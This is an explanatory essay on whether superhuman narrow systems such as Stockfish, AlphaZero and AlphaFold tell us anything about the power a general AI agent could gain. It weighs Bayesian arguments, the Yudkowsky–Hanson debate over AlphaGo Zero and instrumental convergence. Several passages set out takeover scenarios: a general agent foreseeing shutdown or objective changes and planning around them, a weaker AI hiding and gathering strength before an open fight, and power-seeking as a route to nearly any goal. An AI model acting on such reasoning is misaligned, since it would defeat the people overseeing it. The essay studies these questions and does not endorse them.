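# Do Chess Engines and AlphaFold Tell Us Anything About the Power of Agentic General AI?

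## What is the argument from chess engines and AlphaFold?

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. In 1997 IBM's engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and engines have pulled further ahead of people ever since. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory otherwise takes months or years. Chess engines and AlphaFold are narrow AI, which means that people build each system for one kind of task, and they far outperform any person at those tasks. None of these systems has gained power of its own, if power means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against resistance, through money, machines, information, people or force.

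Some writers take this record as evidence about general AI agents. A general AI can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody built it for. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting to what happens. Many people who worry about AI expect that a general AI agent much more capable than humans could end up with great power, perhaps more than humans could take back. According to the argument from narrow cases, superhuman narrow AI gained no great power, so superhuman general AI need not gain it either.

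Much of the dispute turns on what these machines compute and what comes out of them, so it helps to know how they work.

### The machines

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine with two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search plays out possible sequences of moves and replies, and the evaluation gives a score to each position where the search stops. Stockfish then works backwards from those scores, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best result. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of the work by dropping any line once a better alternative provably rules it out. On the fastest hardware, the current version, Stockfish 18 (January 2026), searches more than 500 million positions a second. The Stockfish team describes it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap machines.

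Stockfish's evaluation used to consist of human chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version, in which programmers listed features of a position such as pawn structure, king safety and the mobility of the pieces, gave each one a weight, and added up the total. In 2020 the developers introduced a small neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that are adjusted during training until its outputs fit the examples. The Stockfish team removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1, though people still design most of the search.

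AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, relies much more on its network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a single value that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many lines from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. The more often the search tries a move, the more likely AlphaZero is to play it. This search is slower but far more selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the Stockfish of the time.

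AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random numbers in its network and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. After each game, training nudged the network's value estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search had favoured. Since the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, the network always had a somewhat stronger player to imitate. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of this training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. The training method was general enough to master Go and shogi (Japanese chess) as well, but each game needed a fresh network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

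Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source engine with the same design. Its developers explain that volunteers' computers download the latest network, play it against itself and send the games to servers, which train the next network on them. The two families of engine have since mixed, and Stockfish's developers now train their evaluation network on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has scored.

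AlphaFold works on a different kind of problem, with no opponent and no moves. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes in the chain's sequence and those of related proteins. The related sequences help because parts of the chain that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. AlphaFold then predicts the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The network learned from structures that laboratories had already determined, and then also from its own most confident predictions for a further set of sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

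AlphaFold's main test was a blind competition in 2020 on protein structures not yet public. Its typical error along the backbone of the protein was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. By September 2024 the public AlphaFold database held over 214 million predicted structures, compared with roughly 225,000 that experimenters had determined, according to *A new age in structural S-layer biology*, a paper on the protein coats of microbes. "Superhuman" means something slightly different here than in chess. There was never a human champion of protein folding, so the fair comparison is with laboratory work, which AlphaFold often matches in accuracy and does far faster.

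### Measuring the gap

Chess has an unusually good yardstick for skill, the Elo rating. It is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. In the version that Glickman and Doan (2025) set out in *The US Chess Rating system*, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

The difference here is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, so a lead enters as a negative number. For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. For a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2, and 10^−2 is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a slightly different curve. Its table also gives 64% for a lead of 100, and it rounds the expected score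 up to 100% for any lead above 735.

AlphaZero's match against Stockfish ended with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, or 64 points out of 100. That score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 rating points, though people remember the match as one-sided. Strong players draw often, which compresses rating gaps at the top. The gap between engines and people is larger. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at about 3700 and the human record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. Given that 818-point gap, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, most likely from two draws. That figure is rough, because ratings are only strictly comparable among players who regularly play each other, and engines and grandmasters no longer do.

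### The argument

The fullest statement of the argument is Ted Sanders's forum essay *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, AGI artificial general intelligence). Sanders writes about chess. With Go and AlphaFold added, the reasoning comes out like this:

1. In chess, Go and protein structure prediction, narrow AI has left the best human efforts far behind.
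2. This superiority brought no sweeping advantage. The systems mostly do what human experts do, only better. They can still lose from a bad enough starting position, and none of them gained power of its own.
3. A superhuman general AI would run into the same sort of limits.
4. So a superhuman general AI need not gain great power.

Sanders supports the third premise with physics. However clever a machine is, it has to get energy from somewhere, move that energy around and obey the conservation laws, and people already understand these constraints well. Sanders expects that a superintelligence asked how to make more paperclips would recommend good equipment, cheap metal, large factories and sensible shipping, which is much what a management consultant would say, but better. If asked for a fusion power plant, it would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and then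 ask for experiments, rather than produce a perfect design on the spot.

Sanders sums up the lesson as "Intelligence is not omnipotence." That is a weaker claim than the fourth statement above, since a system could fall well short of omnipotence and still overpower everybody. The stronger claim is the one that matters for deciding how much to fear general AI, and other writers come closer to it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman open with an even older precedent, the pocket calculator, which outdoes every human at arithmetic and has never made anyone fear a takeover. They grant that game-playing AI is more worrying than a calculator because it needs no human in the loop, its own makers do not fully understand how it works, and training like AlphaZero's produces a system that will accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. They still think the case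 for humans losing control of AI rests on assumptions that current evidence does not justify.

### What did not happen after AlphaZero

The evidence for the second premise is a list of things one might have expected from a godlike chess player and did not get.

AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret winning shortcuts. Silver and colleagues found that it discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and played them frequently during training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so this is strong evidence that human opening theory was sound.

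Sanders also argues that experts can follow most of AlphaZero's play. A grandmaster can usually explain why a move AlphaZero chose is a serious candidate, sometimes after playing out a few variations, but may be unable to say why it chose that move over another good one. When DeepMind examined the network's internals, it found quantities resembling familiar human concepts, such as the balance of material between the two sides. Sanders acknowledges that DeepMind also found plenty that nobody could interpret.

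Sanders counts 24 AlphaZero losses in 1,200 games against Stockfish, 5 as white and 19 as black. The total fits a second test in the DeepMind paper, which consisted of twelve matches of 100 games, with each game starting from a popular human opening. AlphaZero lost no games in the main match, where it chose its own openings. The losses therefore show that it could lose to another engine from positions it had not picked, but not how likely it was to lose to a person on equal terms. Sanders adds that AlphaZero's superiority holds only in symmetric fights, and estimates that a grandmaster would reliably beat it if it started without its queen.

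People draw different conclusions from flaws of this kind. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents a position that any beginner can recognise as a dead draw, because one side has walled itself in, but that Stockfish scores as winning for the side with more pieces. The paper concludes that an AI can have embarrassing gaps and still beat people decisively in the contest that matters, which could be a contest for control of the future.

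The last item on the list is human chess, which Sanders says AlphaZero did not transform. Players became fonder of pushing the pawns on the edge of the board and more willing to give up pawns to cramp the opponent. Engines in general became indispensable for study, but the average size of errors in world championship games did not drop suddenly in the 2000s or 2010s. At most, its long-running decline sped up slightly.

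The evidence here is more mixed than for the other items on the list. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford reports a study by Strittmatter and colleagues that measured how often players in 125 years of professional tournaments chose the move Stockfish considers best. The share rises with players' year of birth, and rises faster for those born after about 1980, who were still learning when strong engines became available at home. This looks like a real effect on a whole generation, not just a few champions. But players who prepare with Stockfish will match its choices more often partly because they have studied them, and not only because they play better. Engines probably made professionals noticeably better without changing what good chess looks like.

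### The reply from Go

One of the first commenters on Sanders's essay says that Go went differently. The best Go programs play openings that nobody favoured in 2015, including some that experts thought were bad. The commenter's example is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone deep in a corner that the opponent has already begun to claim. Teachers used to warn against doing this so early. Human players have adopted the programs' opening sequences.

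If that is right, the second premise is weaker in Go than in chess, because superhuman Go play turned up ideas that a long human tradition had missed or rejected. The commenter does not claim that Go programs are unbeatable. People win with a large enough handicap, and some have beaten a top program on equal terms by copying the style of a second program trained specifically to defeat it. The commenter suggests comparing the games in order: people can learn nothing from a perfect machine in noughts and crosses, a little from machines in chess, and a good deal more in Go. The trend across all three suggests a different conclusion from chess alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, makes a related point about rich and simple domains in the same thread.

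### The objection, and two replies to it

Someone who gives the Go reply still accepts that games are a fair sample and only wants more of them. The main objection is to the third premise. People who raise it deny that these systems tell us much about a general AI agent, and their objection has three parts.

Chess engines and AlphaFold have no goals in the world. The objection in the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* is that Stockfish and AlphaZero rank only positions on a board, not other states of the world. AlphaFold does not even have an opponent to beat, since it only predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence.

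They also had no model of the world beyond their task. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions, and a chess engine's covers only chess. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this missing ability "strategic awareness". A planning system has it if its models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

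Finally, they had no way to act outside the task. AlphaZero can only make legal moves, and AlphaFold only outputs coordinates with confidence scores. Neither can send a message, spend money or run another program unless a person builds the connection. On this view, a system without goals, a model of the world or the means to act on it would gain no power however skilled it was, so it is neither surprising nor reassuring that these systems gained none.

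Defenders of the argument have two replies. The first is that the cases still show diminishing returns, with each gain in skill improving results less than the last, and that a general agent would face the same limit. The second is that the people and organisations operating the machines supplied the missing agency (setting a goal, planning for it and acting on the plan), and that even these combinations of human purpose and superhuman skill did not come to dominate anyone. Barak and Edelman offer support for both replies. They argue that chaos in the real world limits how much superior reasoning can add to long-term strategy, and that in any contest a scheming AI would face humans with narrow AI of their own, including protein-folding tools.

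## When does a narrow system count as evidence about a general one?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold gained no power of their own. They disagree about how much that should change anyone's mind about general AI. The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A smoke alarm's silence is good evidence that there is no fire, because a fire would probably have set it off. But if the alarm has no battery, it will be silent either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the silence is no evidence about whether there is a fire.

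The ratio also fixes how far to move. Someone who starts with certain odds on a claim multiplies them by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. A ratio of 4 turns that into 4 to 1, or 80%, and a ratio of ¼ turns it into 1 to 4, or 20%.

### Three claims

The narrow cases might bear on at least three claims, and people often slide from one to another:

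- Claim A: a superhuman general AI agent would gain decisive power, meaning more than humans could take back.
- Claim B: intelligence alone is enough for power, even in a system with no goals and no way to act on the world.
- Claim C: enough skill overcomes any lack of resources.

Claim A is the one people worry about, and the one the argument from narrow cases addresses. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities, but they show which claims the evidence bears on.

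Suppose that, before looking at the narrow systems, someone gives a 50% chance to A, the claim that a general agent would gain decisive power. If A is false, a chess engine certainly would not gain such power either, so the probability of seeing narrow systems gain none is 1. If A is true, the narrow systems were still very likely to gain none. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, gives the reason in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). A person who plays against AlphaGo is sure to lose, but loses only a game of Go. If we set this second probability at 0.99, the odds on A become 0.99 to 1, and belief in A falls from 50% to about 49.7%.

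Adding more examples does not help much. Counting ten powerless systems as ten separate observations would lower A to 47.5%, and even that overstates their effect, because the same explanation covers all ten.

AlphaZero's failure to acquire money and computers of its own is only weak evidence against A, even though success would have been overwhelming evidence for A, because success was very unlikely to begin with. On these numbers, someone at 50% had a 0.5% chance of seeing something that would make them certain of A, and a 99.5% chance of seeing something that would lower their belief by a quarter of a percentage point. The expected rise and fall in belief are equal. For belief in A to fall from 50% to 20%, A would have had to imply a 75% chance that the narrow systems would gain power, and it is hard to find anyone worried about general AI who expected that of a chess engine.

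The evidence against B is much stronger. If intelligence alone brought power, chess engines should have gained some, because they play chess better than any human in history. If their lack of power has a probability of 0.01 when B is true and 1 when B is false, belief in B should drop from 50% to about 1%. A defender of B could reply that it applies only to general intelligence, but then chess engines are not evidence for or against it.

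Claim A, that a superhuman general agent would gain power, follows from claim B, that intelligence alone is enough to gain it. This helps explain why the argument persuades some people and not others. Someone who gave A a 50% chance, with half of that resting on B, would have to lower it to about 34% after seeing that chess engines have no power. Someone who never believed B would hardly have to change their estimate. Miles is in the second group. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, a 2025 interview with Shapira, he says that if AI systems can solve a very wide range of problems, including social ones, "and they want something", they will probably get it. This is a version of A with conditions that no chess engine meets.

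The evidence on C comes from a different observation, that an amateur has beaten Stockfish when the engine started without its queen. The blogger titotal describes this experiment in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. The strictest form of C can be rejected without an experiment, because a player with only a king cannot checkmate anybody. A more interesting version covers only handicaps that still leave the stronger player able to win. If that version is true, an amateur should hardly ever win with an extra queen, so we assume a probability of 0.05. If it is false, we assume 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1/18, and belief in this version of C falls from 50% to about 5%.

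An engine later trained for queen odds does much better against people than Stockfish, so Stockfish's play should not be treated as a fair sample of what superhuman skill can do without a queen in that calculation. Raising the first probability from 0.05 to 0.5 to allow for this leaves belief in C at 36%.

### From the chessboard to the world

All of this concerns C as a claim about chess. Whether skill can make up for missing resources in a struggle between people and a general AI agent is a further question, and the evidence gets weaker on the way there. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the world resembles chess in this respect, and that otherwise the chess result is irrelevant. Then even the stronger figure of 5% has to be mixed with the original 50%:

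0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41%

Evidence that came close to refuting C on the chessboard has moved it by nine points in the world.

One in five is a guess, and the differences between chess and the world do not all favour the same side. titotal lists several that favour the cleverer side: secret information, a far larger choice of strategies, new technology, and the chance to win over the other side's allies. But the gap in resources could also be much greater than a queen. An AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for its electricity and servers. Readers raised further differences on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. One pointed out that a clever side with few resources would avoid an open fight, and would hide, make alliances and gather strength first, none of which a chess player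 can do. Another argued that the real world is so uncertain that superior intelligence helps only on average and over a long time, and might not decide any single contest.

Commenters in the same discussion disagreed sharply about whether the experiment was worth running. One wrote that it gives "essentially zero information about any question of importance", because chess is so unlike the world and Stockfish was not built for handicaps. Another agreed about the flaws but still thought they had learned something from it. This commenter would have changed their mind somewhat if Stockfish had kept winning from an overwhelming material disadvantage.

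The second commenter is right about the logic. If one result would raise someone's confidence in a claim, the other result has to lower it. With the numbers above, a Stockfish win would have raised C for the world from 50% to 58%, and the amateur's win lowers it to 41%. Anyone who calls the experiment worthless must also accept that a Stockfish win would not have been evidence either. Some people would accept that, but they should be asked before they know the result.

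### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Like sceptics, some people who worry about AI takeover reason from narrow systems. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that played only Go. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took it as evidence in a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson. "Foom" is their word for a scenario in which a single AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this a serious danger, while Hanson expected progress to come from many firms, each contributing specialised parts and knowledge, with none getting far ahead.

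Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero fit poorly with Hanson's view. It used no human games and no handcrafted knowledge of Go. Its design was simpler than that of earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two, and it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. People had spent centuries developing opening sequences and tactics, and DeepMind got a stronger program without them. Yudkowsky thought that if accumulated human knowledge were a barrier to rapid AI progress, it should have been a barrier here.

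One laboratory also built the program without needing a market of suppliers to provide the parts. In about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. This progress did not require a program that could improve its own design, an ability that was central to Yudkowsky's original argument for foom.

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was improbable on Hanson's view, while conceding that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He reasoned that if progress would be slow, specialised and dependent on a large market even for an AI with human-like generality, then one team should not have been able to take a program without that generality so far so fast.

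Hanson disagreed about that probability. He replied that the question was how fast one system could grow, relative to the rest of the world, across tasks as broad as the economy. For decades, computer science has had simple, general tools that outdo people at narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these tools, and he had never said that nobody would find more. He claimed that simple tools would not be enough, because most software that does a broad job combines a great many of them in complicated ways.

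Hanson had already made a related point about an earlier version of AlphaGo on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He compared a Go program to a single firm's product and a general AI to a nation. A small, secretive team can sometimes make a big leap with one product. A nation's economy combines the work of a huge number of such teams, so no single invention matters as much, and a nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would fall behind. He therefore saw a leap in Go as quite ordinary. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* notes that even a sudden jump between two versions inside DeepMind would not trouble Hanson.

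Two people can learn very different amounts from the same program if they disagree about how likely it was under each theory. Suppose, using made-up figures, that Yudkowsky and Hanson both think something like AlphaGo Zero had a 60% chance of appearing when it did if Yudkowsky's view is right. If Yudkowsky thinks it had a 20% chance on Hanson's view, the ratio is 3, and a 50% belief in Yudkowsky's view rises to 75%. If Hanson thinks it had a 50% chance on his own view, the ratio is 1.2, and the same belief rises to about 55%. Neither wrote down such figures beforehand, and after the event each side is tempted to decide that its own theory predicted what happened.

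Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, so the 60% above may be too generous to his view. This is a reason for caution, but the evidence is still useful, because an event that surprises both sides favours the side it surprises less.

As further evidence, Hanson wanted a dataset of software projects and innovations, which might reveal a class of AI programs with unusually broad uses and unusually large leaps. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who now relied on the assumption that the world is much harder to learn than Go should write it down and watch for signs that it was false. Hanson was not persuaded, and in a later podcast, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (Hanania), he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1%.

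AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a machine can surpass people without absorbing centuries of human expertise, at least where it can practise easily and the rules determine who won. It is much weaker evidence that one laboratory with a general AI could outpace the rest of the world. A broader system would be a better test of that. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, observed that much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They too used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task. This supports Yudkowsky's view about simplicity with evidence from systems far more general than a Go program. It gives less support to the idea that one developer would be alone in the lead, since several other companies soon built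 comparable models.

### The amateur and the grandmaster

According to titotal, Miles compared humanity fighting a general AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. The amateur can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will lose the game, so there is little point in asking exactly how the AI would win.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument using Stockfish 17. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they only need to know that Stockfish is the better player to predict the winner. The page extends this to AIs that steer events in the real world, arguing that as they get smarter, their actions become harder to predict but it becomes easier to predict that they will achieve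 their goals.

Chess shows that we can be sure of an outcome without being able to describe how it will come about. It is therefore a mistake to be reassured, as people often are, when they ask for a detailed story of how an AI could defeat humanity and don't get a convincing one.

But people are confident that engines will beat humans at chess because the players start with equal forces, the rules do not change, and engines have been winning for decades. General AI agents have no such record against humanity, and the two sides would not start with equal forces. titotal objects that the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish beats an amateur after giving up its queen, when in the experiment it usually lost. An engine trained for the handicap does better, which weakens the example, but the reasoning still fails because someone who knows only that one side is smarter does not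 know how large a handicap it can overcome.

In the interview *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), Miles explains his principle for applying results from narrow systems to general ones. He sees narrow and general AI as two ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero is more general than Stockfish, and MuZero, a later DeepMind system that also learned Atari video games, is more general still. At the far end, one could think of a general AI as a narrow AI whose domain is physical reality.

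On this view, Clearer Thinking's guest can explain why AlphaGo is harmless but a general agent might not be. People who dislike what AlphaGo is doing can switch it off or change its objective, and it can't plan around either action because neither is a move in Go. A general agent's domain is the world, which includes those actions, so it can foresee them and plan around them.

That is a good reason to think the powerlessness of narrow systems is weak evidence about A. But it also commits Miles to accepting that, if a general AI is like a chess engine with a larger board, the limits of chess engines should carry over along with their victories. One of those limits is that a chess engine loses from a bad enough starting position.

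### One standard for both sides

A result from a narrow system should count as evidence about a claim on general AI only if the likelihood of that result depends on whether the claim is true, and if a general agent would share whatever produced the result. A simple check is to ask whether one would accept the same inference if it supported the opposite conclusion.

Few people on either side consistently apply the same standard to evidence that supports their view and evidence that doesn't. Someone who dismisses AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise because Go is a closed game with fixed rules should also dismiss AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess openings, which Sanders takes as a hint that a general AI's plans would look familiar. Likewise, anyone who dismisses the queen-odds result because chess is not the real world should not predict humanity's defeat from a game against a grandmaster.

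*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay that overlaps substantially with Sanders's, describes narrow systems such as chess AI as a way to preview superintelligent general AI. It includes an offer to bet that if all the world's grandmasters worked together and took a day over each move, AlphaZero would win a hundred games before they won one. If chess is a preview, this is a worrying part of it, because it implies that human experts would lose even with their efforts pooled and plenty of time to think.

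Narrow systems are most useful as evidence against universal claims, because a single counterexample refutes one. Sceptics can use them to show that intelligence without goals or reach does not bring power, and that the more skilled side does not win from every starting position. Anyone who predicts that a general AI would defeat humanity therefore has to argue from its resources and circumstances, not only from its greater intelligence. People who worry about AI can use narrow systems to show that the best human play was not the limit of possible play, that centuries of accumulated expertise did not protect human players from a machine that had none, and that defeat was not unlikely just because nobody knew how it would happen.

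Neither side can base a confident forecast about general agents on this. AlphaZero's powerlessness makes A at most slightly less likely, and its victories don't make A much more likely. The case for A has to rest mainly on other grounds, such as what agents with goals and access to the world do.

The 0.99 is the figure most open to challenge. It depends on the narrow systems having lacked what a general agent would use to gain power. The more of those things a system had, the more its failure to gain power would count against A. The first dispute is over whether the narrow systems had goals, and Miles gives the sceptics some support. In the conversation with Byford, he describes a chess AI as an agent that chooses its moves to achieve a goal, checkmating the opposing king.

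## Did the narrow systems have goals?

If Miles is right that a chess AI chooses its moves in order to reach checkmate, then a lack of goals can't explain its lack of power. But people mean different things by "goal". A chess engine has a goal under most definitions, while AlphaFold hardly has one under any.

### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to explain three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one traces the electrical signals through the circuits. This is impractical for a working computer but useful for a broken one, or for one that can't move because it is unplugged. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions, assuming that every part works. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent can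 still use the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and certain information about the position, and then asking what the most rational move would be.

On this view, a system has goals if treating it as having goals is a good way to predict it. Dennett sets aside whether the computer really wants anything, because the answer doesn't change the predictions. A player who denies that it wants to win will still lose to it. But he adds that the rationality of a machine built only to play chess is "pinched and artificial."

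Stockfish and AlphaZero pass this test, though not quite in the way Dennett described. His method requires the opponent to work out the best move, and he warned that it can fail when the computer is better at this than the opponent. Nobody can now predict most of Stockfish's moves this way. But if we assume that Stockfish is trying to win, we can still predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing and that it will probably win.

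AlphaFold fits less well. If we say that it aims to find the correct structure, we can predict that its answer will be close to a laboratory's. But we can make the same prediction by assuming only that the program works as designed, which is the design stance. One of Dennett's examples of that stance is predicting that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage approaches the margin, which doesn't require supposing that the typewriter wants to ring it.

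### Goals as explanations

Barak and Edelman define an agent as having a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal, subject to any other aims and constraints.

Suppose an engine gives up its queen and forces checkmate six moves later. The rule "take pieces and protect your own" might explain most of its moves, but not that one. We could add an exception for each such sacrifice, but "it was trying to win" explains them all. Barak and Edelman note that experts often struggle to explain an AlphaZero move when it happens, but can often see by the end of the game which smaller aims it served.

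AlphaFold predicts each protein's structure without setting up its next prediction, so nothing in its record resembles a chess engine sacrificing its queen to gain an advantage later. Saying that AlphaFold "was trying to predict structures" explains no more than saying that it "predicts structures".

However, this definition is broad enough that a thermostat probably meets it, since the shortest explanation of its behaviour is that it was trying to keep the room at a certain temperature. Meeting the definition therefore reveals little about how a system works inside.

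### Planning from a model

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets a stricter test, which he calls agentic planning. A system passes if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has to use a model of what its actions would lead to, and choose actions whose results rate highly by some criterion. It can do this in any way that is close enough for us to predict its behaviour by assuming it plans like this.

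AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero pass Carlsmith's test. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't, because they repeatedly produce the same kind of result without planning for it. Carlsmith does not mention Stockfish, but he counts algorithms that search through possible sequences of actions and evaluate them, as Stockfish does. AlphaZero learned to play from wins and losses, while people wrote most of Stockfish's search, but both choose moves for their consequences on the board.

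A system can pass the test even if it plans only for a single action and has no objective between tasks. It also doesn't need any particular way of acting on the world, and Carlsmith allows that a system that only answers questions could be an agent. AlphaFold fails because it doesn't choose its coordinates for the sake of what will happen once somebody reads them, not merely because coordinates are all it can output. Carlsmith lists classifying proteins, a related task, among those that don't seem to need agentic planning.

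Barak and Edelman distinguish the objective that training optimises from the goals a system appears to follow in use. By that distinction, training AlphaFold for accuracy does not show that accuracy is its goal. DeepMind's training made the network's errors small, but the finished network computes an answer without evaluating which answer would best serve some further end.

It is therefore roughly true that AlphaFold had no goals, but false that the chess engines had none. None of these systems had goals about the wider world, however, and the objection depends only on that.

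### How far a goal reaches

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, judged by the time, the complexity and the number of other agents involved. Such planning might include setting up companies to raise money, running political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Short-term goals by this standard include winning a game of chess, designing a cheap bridge to carry a given load and choosing stocks to maximise next week's return. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal.

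These labels can be confusing, because the introduction to the same essay calls winning the game AlphaZero's long-term goal when comparing it with a single move. Duration alone doesn't determine the label, since a correspondence game might last a year but still involves one opponent and sixty-four squares.

The split between short-term and long-term goals also works better for chess than for people. Barak and Edelman put scientists and engineers on the short-term side, since others can judge a paper or a design on its merits, and the leaders of companies and countries on the long-term side. But some scientists clearly pursue long-term goals. One reader raised the example of the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who had an outline of how to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. The reader objected that nobody could be sure the outline was useful until Grigori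 Perelman turned it into a proof.

Barak and Edelman think that a system trained on short-term goals would reliably acquire a long-term one only if that goal were connected to what the training rewarded. Their example is GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of human writing. If GPT-3 were trying to maximise its total score over a long text, it could accept a few bad scores at the start and then write "blah" for ever, since the next word is very easy to predict after ten repetitions. It doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately. The example is less reassuring about newer models, since developers now also train them with rewards that depend on a long chain of reasoning or actions.

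Besides having different kinds of goal, systems differ in how hard they look for ways to reach their goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) describes an imagined range of systems that begins with a thermostat. A better system might adjust the heating more cleverly, and an even better one might also open and close the windows. Near the far end is a machine that would rebuild the house, pay for research, influence the owner's culture and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

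The far end is a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action scores best on a fixed ranking of outcomes, given what it believes. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculation is too large. Grace therefore uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, including people.

Weak pseudo-agents are less like maximisers than people are. They make some outcome much more likely, but they don't look for new ways to bring it about or change themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace's example is a machine made of an enormous number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it could tidy a house every day. But if the broom cupboard were locked, it wouldn't buy a broom unless somebody had written a rule for that.

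A chess engine does not fit neatly anywhere on this range. AlphaZero's network without its search is a little like the machine made of rules, since it goes straight from a position to promising moves. With the search, the engine is much more than a weak pseudo-agent on the board, where it finds ways to win that nobody taught it, but it pursues no goals outside the game. Grace doubts that one scale can capture all such differences.

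### Why a chess goal gives no reason to gather resources

Many people expect agents with very different goals to seek power, because power would help them achieve nearly any goal. This is called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that resources, information and better thinking increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. If a chess engine has a goal, it may seem odd that the same reasoning does not apply to it.

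A person who badly wanted Stockfish to win might buy a faster machine so that it could search deeper, or might bribe the opponent. But Stockfish chooses a move only by the scores of the positions the move leads to.

Those scores depend on where the pieces are, not on how much money or hardware the engine has. No legal move could change the money or hardware, so neither can make one move better than another. The same is true of a stronger engine, which would only be better at choosing among the same moves.

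Chess engines gather resources on the board. They win pieces, control space and keep their king safe because these things help with almost any plan for winning, though they also give up a queen when that works better. This looks a lot like instrumental convergence, confined to the board because the engine has no options anywhere else. It gives some support to people who worry about general agents, because it suggests that a system planning towards a goal looks for useful means wherever its goal and options extend.

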